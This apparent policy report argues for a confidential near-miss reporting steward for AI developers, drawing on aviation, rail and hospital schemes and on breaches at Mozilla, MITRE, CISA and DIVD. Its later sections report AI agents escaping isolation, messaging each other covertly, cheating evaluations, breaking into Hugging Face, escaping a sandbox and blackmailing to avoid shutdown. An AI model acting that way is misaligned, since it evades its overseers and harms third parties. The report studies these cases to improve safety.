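Cryptography can prove that a developer entered a whole number between 0 and 50, but not that the number is true. Reynolds and colleagues found that the 25 firms were surprised by how small the group's losses were. Several suggested that the firms willing to take part had unusually good security. Under-reporting would have produced the same result, and the researchers could not inspect any firm's submission to check. According to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), one firm's wrongly formatted data had already caused trouble in SCRAM's first round. A developer could enter zero every year and still receive the group's figures. The airlines withhold benchmarks from companies that contribute nothing, but nobody could enforce that rule here without seeing the contributions.

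Some answers need follow-up questions. In SCRAM's first round, every firm said it blocked unauthorised ports, the network entry points that attackers often use, yet attacks through those ports caused some of the largest losses. An analyst who could phone the firms might have learned whether the blocks had failed or had never covered the whole network. Encrypted messages would let an analyst question an engineer without learning the engineer's name or employer, but the analyst would still have to read the answers.

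The firms must also choose their questions in advance. The university writes the code for any new measure before each two-week session in Boston, and the council cannot add one after the session begins. This works for pay gaps, because the council knows what it is looking for. A secret count of pilots who followed Boeing 757s too closely would have missed the turbulence problem that NASA heard about, because the pilots who had trouble were keeping the prescribed distance.

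### Combining cryptography with a steward

Massachusetts let researchers see the raw data before applying cryptography. Employers had submitted PDF forms, some handwritten, which the researchers kept in a locked room on computers that had never been online. Because they could read the forms, the researchers could correct or exclude the duplicates, wrong formats and inconsistent answers they found. They then analyzed the data using secure computation and added noise to the results. Employers had to trust a few researchers, but the results were cleaner than they could have been under a system that hid the raw data from everyone. The state used secure computation and added noise again for its *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard* (2026), which covers about 760,000 private-sector employees.

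AI developers could keep their counts secret from the steward while letting it audit a few. Each developer would submit a cryptographic commitment to its count, which would hide the number and prevent the developer from changing it later. Every year the steward would open one developer's commitment at random and compare the count with that developer's internal logs. With six developers, one that always under-reported would have a 60% chance of being audited within five years. The audit would not catch incidents that the developer had kept out of its logs.

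The steward could also use private matching to decide when to get involved. Boston University adapted its system for Callisto, a service that matches survivors of sexual violence who have named the same attacker. Developers could likewise keep their reports sealed until two matched, then let the steward interview both firms. The steward would also know that a second firm had the weakness, which would make it safer to publish the details.

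The drawback is that the first report of a danger stays sealed until another developer reports the same one. If United's report of the early descent toward Dulles had been sealed this way, the warning might have come only after the TWA crash. Developers would therefore need a way to send an urgent report straight to the steward, who could read it and warn the others that day.

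## A store of dangerous findings as a target

A steward that can read an urgent report also has to store it safely. At present, a hacker who wants to know the weaknesses of six AI developers has to break into six companies. A steward would put those weaknesses in one place, often before anyone had fixed them. Developers build similar systems, so one company's report could also help a hacker attack the other five, even if the company that reported the weakness has already fixed it.

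### Existence, location and method

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. Under this definition, a confidential file that somebody could steal is already a hazard.

Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, sometimes merely from a demonstration that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the most potent, which saves an adversary a long search. These three correspond roughly to three kinds of content in a near-miss report, which the table illustrates using the invented agent that made a forbidden change through several small commands.

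| Content | In the example | Use to an attacker | Use to an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a danger exists | An agent got past a monitor | Shows that an attempt could succeed | A reason to check |
| Where it lies | The monitor checked each command separately | Shows what to attack | Often enough to test and repair a similar monitor |
| A usable method | The exact commands that the monitor allowed | Something to copy | A way to confirm that the repair works |

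Engineers can do most of their work knowing only a flaw's location, so a steward could leave out many of the methods, but the location is dangerous too. Bostrom warns that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A skilled attacker may need only the general idea to work out the rest, especially with AI models that are good at finding software flaws.

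### What intruders have taken

Several organisations that hold sensitive findings have described break-ins.

| Organisation | What the intruders took | Time before it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser | Records of 185 non-public bugs, 53 of them severe security flaws | About a year, possibly two |
| MITRE | Data from a research network | More than three months |
| CISA | Nothing, as far as its investigators could tell | Up to three days |
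| F5, a security company | Source code and details of undisclosed flaws | At least a year, according to press reports |

Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) gives the most detailed account. An intruder obtained the password of a user who could see confidential bugs, probably because the user had reused it on another website that leaked it. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe flaws when the intruder read about them. The other ten stayed open for between a few days and 335 days afterwards. Somebody used one of them to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla had no evidence of attacks using the other nine.

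Intruders entered MITRE and CISA through the same product, Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff reach a private network from outside. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* reports that hackers got into MITRE's research network on 31 December 2023, before the flaws they used were publicly known. They sent data out on 19 January, and MITRE did not discover the breach until April. Crumpton and Clancy (2024) explain in *Infiltrating Defenses* that the hackers used an administrator's account to create virtual machines, simulated computers that did not appear in MITRE's inventory. MITRE blames a Chinese state group. When MITRE (2024) disclosed the breach, it had found no sign that the hackers reached its core network or its partners' systems, which should have reassured the airlines that send it data. It also said it had followed all the advice from Ivanti and the government.

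CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool held information on dangerous chemicals at American plants, along with the plants' weaknesses and security plans. An intrusion into the tool lasted from 23 to 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, and it found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the compromised Ivanti device. But it could not rule out that someone had read the files, so it wrote to the plants on 20 June, almost five months later (CISA, 2024). Officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*.

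A more recent victim, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), does work much like a steward's. It investigates security flaws and warns the organisations they affect. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, titled its case file on the attack "When, not if". Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that the attackers used AI agents and two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the software behind the institute's ticket system. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an agent took full control in seconds, stole data and moved on to other services.

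The attack exposed 15,409 email addresses, according to *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System* (Touil, 2026). A steward that promised to keep its reporters' identities secret could seriously harm them by losing such a list, even if the reports themselves stayed safe. Such a fast attack also leaves staff little chance to intervene, so the damage depends largely on what the system holds when the intruder gets in.

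### Compared with leaving findings where they are

Supporters of a steward can reply that dangerous findings already sit in companies' own systems. State hackers took details of flaws that F5 was still working on (Underhill, 2025, *F5 Breach*), although F5 had not pooled its findings with anyone. The company detected the hackers on 9 August 2025. *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes their access as long-term, and BeyondMachines cites a Bloomberg report that it had lasted at least 12 months. So the fair comparison is between the risk with a steward and the risk companies already run.

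Suppose that each of six developers has a 5% chance a year of a breach that exposes its findings, that the steward has a 2% chance, and that breaches are independent. One developer finds and fixes a weakness that all six share. The other five would take a year to find and fix it without a warning, or two months with one.

| Who holds the details | Chance of theft within a year | Chance within a year that one breach exposes all six firms' findings | Chance of theft before the other five fix the weakness |
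|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that found it | 5% | None | 5% |
| That developer and the steward | 6.9% | 2% | 1.2% |
| All six developers and the steward | 28% | 28% | 5.3% |

The steward's copy of the findings makes theft more likely, but the steward's warning to members leaves a thief much less time to use what they steal. This advantage disappears if the steward sends every member the full details, because a breach at any of the seven organisations would then expose them. The steward should therefore send members only what they need to find and fix the weakness in their own systems.

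The probabilities are invented, and the steward's 2% may be too low. A combined store would attract more capable attackers than any one company's records, and a charity with CHIRP's budget could not afford an AI company's security team. But even if the steward had a 10% chance of a breach, the 1.2% in the last column would rise only to 2.6%. Breaches are also correlated. MITRE's technology chief said that the Ivanti attacks had compromised more than 1,700 organisations, so several developers could lose their findings at once even without a steward.

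The result depends more on how quickly the other developers can fix the weakness. With the original figures, a warning has to shorten that time by about 28% to offset the risk from the extra copy. If nobody knows how to fix the weakness, storing the details with a steward only adds risk, unless the steward's analysts can help find a solution. Using a steward also makes it possible for one breach to expose every finding, which may matter more than the average if the findings together are much more dangerous than any one of them.

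### Defences and what they cost analysts

Refusing to collect working methods protects the store even if every other defence fails. The steward could ask the developer where the weakness lies and how it was fixed, without asking for the method. But its analysts would find it harder to check the report, or to tell whether two companies' methods exploit the same weakness. They could ask the developer to run a test, but they would be relying on a company with a reason to play down the problem. Some engineers will include a method anyway, so somebody has to screen each report and delete any method before it reaches the backups.

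Splitting records between custodians limits what one break-in can expose. One organisation could hold the names and another the reports, using different software so that the same flaw would not open both. Unlike the cryptographic splitting of counts, this also covers written accounts. But an analyst who wanted to question an engineer would have to ask the organisation holding the names to arrange the call, and would not notice if three reports came from the same team, which might point to a problem with that team's tools.

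Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against someone using the account of an analyst who is allowed to read the records. The intruders at Mozilla and MITRE both used genuine accounts. A steward could reduce this danger by encrypting its archive so that any three of five key holders must act together to open it. If an intruder has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%. But if each key holder answers the phone on 60% of nights, at least three will answer on only 68% of nights, so analysts with an urgent question about old reports would have to wait until morning about one night in three. New reports, which are the most likely to describe unfixed weaknesses, would have to stay outside this system so that analysts could send warnings the same day.

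Access logs help an organisation limit the damage after a theft. Mozilla could tell from its logs which bugs the intruder had opened and when, so it knew which ten to worry about. It had not noticed the unusual reading at the time, and it promised closer auditing afterwards. A steward could set an alarm for anyone who opens far more records than usual. But analysts often find unexpected connections by reading widely, so the alarm would also go off during some of the most useful work, and a strict daily limit would prevent that work.

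Deletion dates reduce the number of records a thief can take, but they do less to protect the most dangerous ones, which describe weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed. Suppose a steward receives 30 serious reports a year, and developers take two months to fix each weakness. At any time, the store holds about five reports of unfixed weaknesses. If the steward keeps records for five years, it also holds about 145 reports of fixed ones. Deleting those 145 would protect companies from embarrassment and lawsuits, but the five dangerous reports would remain. An intruder who went unnoticed for three months would see another seven or eight new reports arrive.

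Old records are valuable to analysts as well. The first airline study of false terrain warnings used data going back decades, and a steward that deleted everything after a year could not do similar work. It could keep a few coded fields, such as the type of monitor and how staff noticed the problem, and delete the written account. But analysts could then no longer search old reports for something nobody had thought to code.

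Deleting names also makes it harder for the steward to tell people about a breach. CISA had not collected addresses for the people whose details were in its chemical tool, because it had no authority to do so, and it had to ask the plants to tell them. A steward with six member companies could easily warn all six, but if it had destroyed its reporters' names, it would not know which engineers to contact.

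### Insiders

A dishonest analyst would already have access to the findings. A steward for AI developers needs analysts who understand advanced AI, and many of those people have worked for one of the developers or would like to. Bostrom mentions hiring a rival's employees as one way companies obtain each other's secrets. An analyst who left the steward to join a contributor could bring a good knowledge of its competitors' weaknesses without copying any files.

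The steward could run background checks and bar analysts from joining a contributor for a year after they leave. Both measures would make it harder to recruit experts, who are few and can earn far more elsewhere. Vetting also creates sensitive records. After the CISA intrusion, the Department of Homeland Security concluded that the people most at risk were those whom the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. The records dated back to December 2015 and included names, dates of birth and, in some cases, passport numbers. SecurityWeek reports that the incident could have affected up to 100,000 people.

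Vetting cannot stop an outsider who steals an honest employee's password, so the steward also has to limit what each account can open. Mozilla did this after its breach, and also required two-factor authentication for users with access to confidential bugs. A steward could give each analyst only one category of report and require a second person's approval before anyone exported a file. But an analyst who reads only about deceptive models may miss a link to a monitoring failure in a colleague's files. A few senior analysts would need to see everything, and they would be the most valuable targets for bribery or blackmail.

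### Government demands

A regulator might want to search the store for violations, officials in an emergency might need to know which models share a dangerous weakness, and an intelligence agency might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. Legal protections can block some government demands for the store, but a foreign government need not respect them. A steward cannot hand over a method it never collected, just as NASA cannot hand over names it has destroyed.

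The steward could also place its five key holders in five countries. If opening the archive takes three keys, no single government could force it open or block access by ordering its own key holder to refuse. The analysts and their computers would still have to be in some country, and its government could demand whatever they were working on.

Each copy that a government obtains becomes another target. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes a reported breach of an unclassified system used by American intelligence agencies. The Hacker News' *Thomson Reuters Court Software Breach May Have Exposed SSNs and Sealed Data* (2026) reports that an intruder obtained court files that may include sealed information. If a judge ordered a steward to produce a report under seal, the report could still leak through the court's software supplier.

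A steward could offer to show officials a record on its own premises instead of sending them a copy. The officials could leave with the facts they needed for a warning, and any method the steward held would stay on the premises. In an emergency, this would be slower than emailing a file, and prosecutors who wanted evidence for a trial would probably insist on a copy.

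## Evidence that pooled reporting improves safety

Storing near-miss reports creates risks, so a reporting scheme has to prevent enough accidents to justify them. Few researchers have tested whether reporting schemes do this. The strongest evidence comes from American railroads, where evaluators tracked derailments before and after four railroads adopted confidential reporting.

### Reports, fixes and accidents

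Reports are the easiest outcome to count, but their number depends on workers' willingness to report as well as on the danger, as with CHIRP's figures. If a railroad halved its dangerous events while its workers went from reporting one in ten to reporting three in ten, it would still receive 50% more reports. Critics could read that increase as growing danger and supporters as growing trust. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports for fear of looking bad. Outside events can also distort the count. Reports to the American railroads' scheme dropped 64% in 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of trains and many experienced staff left.

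CIRAS, the British rail scheme, received 2,228 reports between 2008 and 2012, according to *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, from the University of Strathclyde, which designed the scheme. About a third of the reports told a company something important that it had not known, and 45% led to tangible improvements. One revealed that train drivers had found a loophole in the rules for emergency speed restrictions, and the industry then closed it.

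The number of fixes depends on what counts as a fix. In 2008–09 CIRAS received more than 300 reports and credited itself with 32 "tangible changes", about one for every ten reports. By 2011–12 half of its 855 reports had led to "positive action". Companies may have become much more responsive, or CIRAS may have started using a looser definition.

Some fixes are weaker than others. A memo may not work when a driver is tired, but a physical barrier still does. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) sorted 232 corrective actions by American railroads. Only 15.5% changed equipment or engineering, while 43.5% were administrative, such as new procedures or training, and 27.2% were signs, job aids and other messages.

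Accidents are the most important measure of safety, but the worst ones are too rare to show whether a reporting scheme works. Suppose an industry expects two fatal crashes a decade and a scheme halves that number. The chance of a decade without a fatal crash would rise from 14% to 37%, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the scheme works. Railroads offer a better test because minor derailments are common enough to measure changes in their rate.

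### Derailments at four railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began piloting the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. Workers report to an outside body, which de-identifies each report and sends it to a review team at the worker's own railroad. NASA and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) both served as the outside body during the pilots. The review team, made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, looks for causes and proposes fixes. Workers who report are protected from discipline for certain mistakes.

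Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied pilot programs at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak for five years each. Their results identify the sites only by number.

| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before C3RS took effect | Afterwards | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
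| 1 | Derailments due to human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% |
| 2 | Derailments due to damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | No comparison |
| 4 | Derailments due to human error, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | −39% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence that C3RS prevented accidents. Its review team had a camera installed in the yard and reflective markers put on switches so crews could see which way the switches were set. Derailments then fell by far more than chance would explain. A comparison site on the same railroad had a small rise in derailments, which could easily have been chance.

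However, Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate and still had the higher rate at the end. With that many derailments, it probably had more easy problems to fix, and its managers had more reason to fix them. Site 1 also ran another safety programme aimed at human error for part of the period. Ranney and colleagues reply that both sites had the same senior manager and similar staffing and traffic, so a difference between them is plausibly due to C3RS. That is reasonable, but with only one site in each group, something else about Site 1 could have caused the improvement.

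At Site 4, derailments also fell by 41%, but they fell almost as much in parts of the railroad without C3RS, so the scheme probably had no effect there. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, and their smaller improvements could also have had causes other than C3RS.

Site 2's result is also statistically fragile. Its "before" figure includes seven later months in which nobody reported a damaged switch to C3RS. The monthly rates imply about 43 derailments in 54 months of little or no C3RS use and 25 in 45 months of heavier use. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The evaluators did find a significant effect after adjusting for snow, which can cause derailments and was unusually heavy during the C3RS years. But their adjustment relied on the strong assumption that twice as much snow brings twice as many derailments.

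Staff at Site 2 gave a convincing account of how C3RS could have helped. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch damages it. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves without telling a manager, leaving a switch that could derail the next train. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their managers, who had the switch repaired. If this explains the improvement, it came from the protection rather than from the neutral third party, because crews reported the urgent danger directly to management.

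At Site 3, where another safety programme was also running, the fall in derailments narrowly missed the evaluators' threshold for statistical significance. Disciplinary hearings there fell by 39%, saving an estimated $890,000, but protecting workers from discipline reduces hearings whether or not it improves safety. The evaluators also couldn't measure progress on speeding, the most common subject of reports, because railroads normally record serious speeding by suspending a driver's certification, and drivers who reported themselves to C3RS kept theirs.

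Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many reports lacked useful detail, apparently because workers filed them mainly to avoid punishment. Workers did little to help carry out fixes. The railroad also disciplined one worker over an offense connected with a C3RS report, and that worker lost six months' work. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2.

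The evaluators were not fully independent. Most worked for or with the Volpe Center, which is in the same government department as the FRA, and one worked for the FRA itself. The FRA used their findings to recruit railroads and justify the scheme's funding. Still, the evaluators published Site 4's failure in detail and reported that both freight railroads left after the pilots. The railroad with Site 1 left despite a 41% fall in derailments, because the parties there could not agree on how to run the scheme.

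### After the pilots

C3RS has since grown, but the evidence for it has not become stronger. HSToday reports that 23 of nearly 800 American railroads belonged in August 2022. An FRA comparison available to Multer and colleagues found lower accident rates at members than at non-members in some cases, but not consistently over time. Railroads that volunteer may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower rate would not show that C3RS was responsible.

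Most of the railroads that Multer and colleagues studied did not formally track their fixes or check whether they worked. The researchers nevertheless interpret the long-term growth in reports as a sign of success, which Site 4's experience gives good reason to doubt.

In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers the first nine months of a pilot at one of them. It examines how the railroad ran the scheme and does not measure whether accidents fell. Workers doubted that reports would stay confidential, partly because the railroad tended to drop safety initiatives after a year. Each of the three terminals in the pilot had its own review team, and one team replaced some outdated terminology that could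 cause mistakes. When researchers asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed fixing it there, even though the terminals belonged to the same company and were not competitors.

### The 83% fall in airline risk

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to achieve it. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The airlines' trade association, a CAST member, nominated the team for a major aviation award, and NASA repeated the 83% figure when CAST won.

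The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing*, a MITRE paper (Mwendwa, 2021), gives a similar list of causes, then immediately quotes a former head of the FAA saying that ASIAS "directly contributed" to the country's safety record. A reader could easily conclude that pooling airline data produced much of the fall.

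ASIAS started too late to explain most of the fall in risk. It began in 2007, and by CAST's own estimate risk had already fallen 73% by the end of September that year. If that estimate measures the same thing as the total reported fall, ASIAS can explain at most ten percentage points. It probably explains almost none of them, since CAST did not begin its follow-up to the first ASIAS study until 2009. In 2013, according to AIN, federal auditors found that the FAA's plans to predict risks with ASIAS were "still years away".

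The 73% is also a model's estimate. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, explains the method in AeroSafety World (2007). A CAST team scored past accidents by severity, estimated how much each safety measure would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked which measures airlines and the government had carried out. The estimate therefore depends on CAST's judgement of how well its own measures work.

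Better equipment explains part of the real improvement. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that, as of early 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever crashed by flying into the ground under its pilots' control. Such crashes had been among the leading causes of aviation deaths. CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely even if it had done nothing.

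Flying became safer in the rest of the world too. Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in the following decade and one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017, according to MIT News. Most of the world's airlines did not belong to ASIAS. But other countries copied some of CAST's measures, and China alone committed to 27 of them, so the worldwide trend is not evidence of what would have happened without CAST.

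CAST deserves some of the credit, though mostly for work that did not depend on near misses. Its first team studied ten published crash investigations, and CAST began moving towards incident data only later, when it took up the risk of runway collisions. Its members were rival manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies. Each sent someone senior enough to commit it to action, and together they had completed 40 of 65 safety projects by October 2007. This is good evidence that competitors can agree on fixes and carry them out, which any steward would need them to do, but much weaker evidence that collecting more reports improves safety.

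### Hospitals and the case for fewer reports

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly to imitate aviation, and some of the practice's strongest critics study health care. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari et al., 2007) compared an English hospital's incident reports with a review of about 1,000 patients' records. The reporting system had picked up only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients.

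*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that harm to patients fell or that managers dealt with the underlying causes of errors.

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both aviation and health care, argues that health care copied the visible parts of aviation's system, such as the forms and databases. Hospitals therefore collect too many reports and put too little effort into investigating them and acting on them. A steward that followed this argument would ask for fewer reports and spend more on each one, as CHIRP does.

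Supporters can answer, much as Connell does for ASRS, that a scheme does not need to catch most incidents because it is meant to find dangers. That is a good reason to collect reports about new problems, but a weak reason to collect thousands of reports about patient falls, which hospitals already know about.

Most studies of hospital reporting had weak designs, so they could have missed a real benefit. But hospitals have been collecting reports for decades, and the burden should now be on supporters to demonstrate one. The railroad results suggest that supporters and skeptics are both partly right. Reporting probably reduced accidents at Site 1, but Site 4 collected the most reports and saw no measurable benefit.

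### What pooling itself contributes

The railroad studies are stronger evidence for confidential reporting than for pooling. C3RS mainly returns each railroad's reports to that railroad, so Site 1 improved by learning from its own workers. NASA also publishes de-identified reports and sends alerts to other railroads, but the evaluations do not measure whether one railroad's report prevented an accident at another.

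The best evidence for pooling among competitors is still the fall in false terrain warnings after airlines combined their data, although nobody has shown that it prevented a crash. Shared data can also go unused, as they did before the collision over the Potomac. Figures from Michigan Public (2025) imply that, before the collision, an airliner and a helicopter passed close together near Washington National about once for every 62 commercial flights to or from the airport.

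It is well established that workers will tell a trusted outsider about hazards their managers missed, and that companies fix some of those hazards. Reporting plausibly reduces accidents where managers and workers act on the reports together. No one has measured the extra benefit of sharing reports among rivals.

The FRA could still measure the effect of pooling reports as the large freight railroads join C3RS. It could give every terminal confidential reporting but choose at random which ones receive other railroads' lessons first, then compare derailments between the two groups. The terminals would have to record every derailment, whether or not anyone reported it to C3RS. Otherwise the FRA would again be unable to tell whether a railroad had fewer derailments or only reported fewer.

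## What would count as a near miss at an AI developer

AI developers do not agree on what counts as a near miss in the way that railroads agree on what counts as a derailment. In July 2026 Google knew of three cases in which its Gemini model had got into real companies' protected systems. Willison (2026) recounts that Google did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real and not part of a simulation. By that reasoning these were near misses at most, though the companies whose systems were entered might call them break-ins.

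### A working definition

A definition of a near miss could start from misalignment. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think tank's introduction to testing AI models, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. That definition is too broad for near-miss reporting, since one of CSIS's examples is a chatbot that advises somebody to walk to a car wash. It also leaves out human mistakes, such as accidentally connecting a test computer to the internet.

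A steward would do better to define an AI near miss as an unplanned event in which an AI system, or the arrangements for controlling it, failed in a way that could plausibly have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or another safeguard.

Behaviour is a research finding if researchers set out to provoke it and it stays inside their experiment, and an incident if it harms somebody. Entering an organisation's computers without permission should count as harm even if the intruder breaks nothing, because the organisation has to work out what the intruder saw and replace its passwords. Google's three cases were therefore incidents. OpenAI has drawn a similar line. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wants standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

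The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive, because an engineer shouldn't have to settle that question before filing a report. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, headlines described OpenAI's agent as having gone rogue, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*).

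### Five hard cases

| Case | Classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves in a test built to tempt it | Research finding | The model affects something outside the test |
| A model does the same during real work inside the company | Near miss | Somebody suffers harm, which makes it an incident |
| Staff find a training error before release | Near miss, if the error would have weakened a safeguard | The error could only have made the model less useful |
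| A safeguard fails and nobody exploits it | Near miss, if an AI system was running that could have done serious harm | Nothing dangerous was running, which makes it a precursor |
| An evaluation reveals a worrying capability | Research finding | The model uses the capability without instructions to do so |

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In earlier experiments of the same kind, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The user was fictional, so nobody came close to harm, and researchers can publish such results without a steward's help. Misbehavior by a model doing real work is different. The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing its internal use of one model to build new safeguards. Other developers using similar models would have good reason to want that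 report quickly.

One test can produce both a finding and a near miss. Anthropic told its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to escape from a restricted environment, and its success was a finding about its abilities. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model also put details of the escape online. Its instructions did not cover that, so the posting belongs in a near-miss report.

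Training errors are harder to judge because their effects may never become visible. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* describes how OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of several GPT-5 models, against its own policy. Developers read this reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and grading it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI disclosed the error after releasing the models and found no clear evidence of harm. The error therefore counts as a near miss, but less certainly than a blocked command does, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning would leave little evidence.

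Developers will still disagree about borderline events. A steward should use the definition to sort reports, not to refuse them, or it will lose cases like the unreported near miss over La Guardia.

### Six weeks of warning before the Hugging Face attack

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions and used a shared internal service as a message board. In July, agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test used the board to share their work. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, obtaining a limited amount of private data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

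| Date | Who learned what | What a steward could have received |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | A near-miss report |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team began investigating after agents knocked out the shared service, but its leaders did not know about the board | A second near-miss report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent | An incident report from the victim, which did not yet know whose agent it was |
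| 19–21 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and its staff connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face and the public | An incident report from the developer |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full account, including the late-May sighting | An analysis of the causes |

Agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's computers on 11 July, about six weeks after the late-May sighting. The gap between the two descents toward Dulles was about the same. A useful report in May could have told other developers, in two sentences, that agents in supposedly isolated training runs were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and advised them to check their own. Competitors could not read about the sighting until three months after it happened.

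However, somebody has to recognise that a sighting is worth reporting. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the other team had seen, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. A company that had not told its own security leaders would probably not have told an outsider. A steward that took reports directly from engineers would have had a better chance of finding out, because an engineer might have reported the sighting without first persuading a manager. The steward still could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation, so an early report would have helped other developers more than it helped Hugging Face.

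Better monitoring would also have helped, though it would have given less notice. OpenAI concluded that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running that kind of monitor on these tests.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there that they attributed to AI agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used the site for about two months to share tips on cheating in their evaluations.

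It is less clear than in the Hugging Face case who knew about this, and when. The researchers' report and a Reuters story appeared on 4 September. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, but did not say when it had learned of it. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but did not say when.

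The agents that pooled answers on a forgotten wiki did little direct harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that they reportedly made backup pages to get around a moderator's deletions, and that OpenAI disputed calling the activity hacking. It was an incident, since a stranger had to clean up after the agents, but engineers could learn more from it as a warning because the agents were behaving much like those that went on to break into another company.

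The employees who said they had known for weeks are the kind of people who write to NASA. A confidential report from one of them could have told other developers which training conditions produced the behaviour, while leaving OpenAI's name out. (If executives did silence staff, that accusation belongs with a whistleblower hotline.)

Outsiders can find an agent's posts without being able to determine what caused them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, but who could not connect most of the new sites to any company. A steward could send the list of sites to every developer, ask each to search its own logs, and share the findings with all of them without naming the companies involved.

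### Whether one developer's lesson helps another

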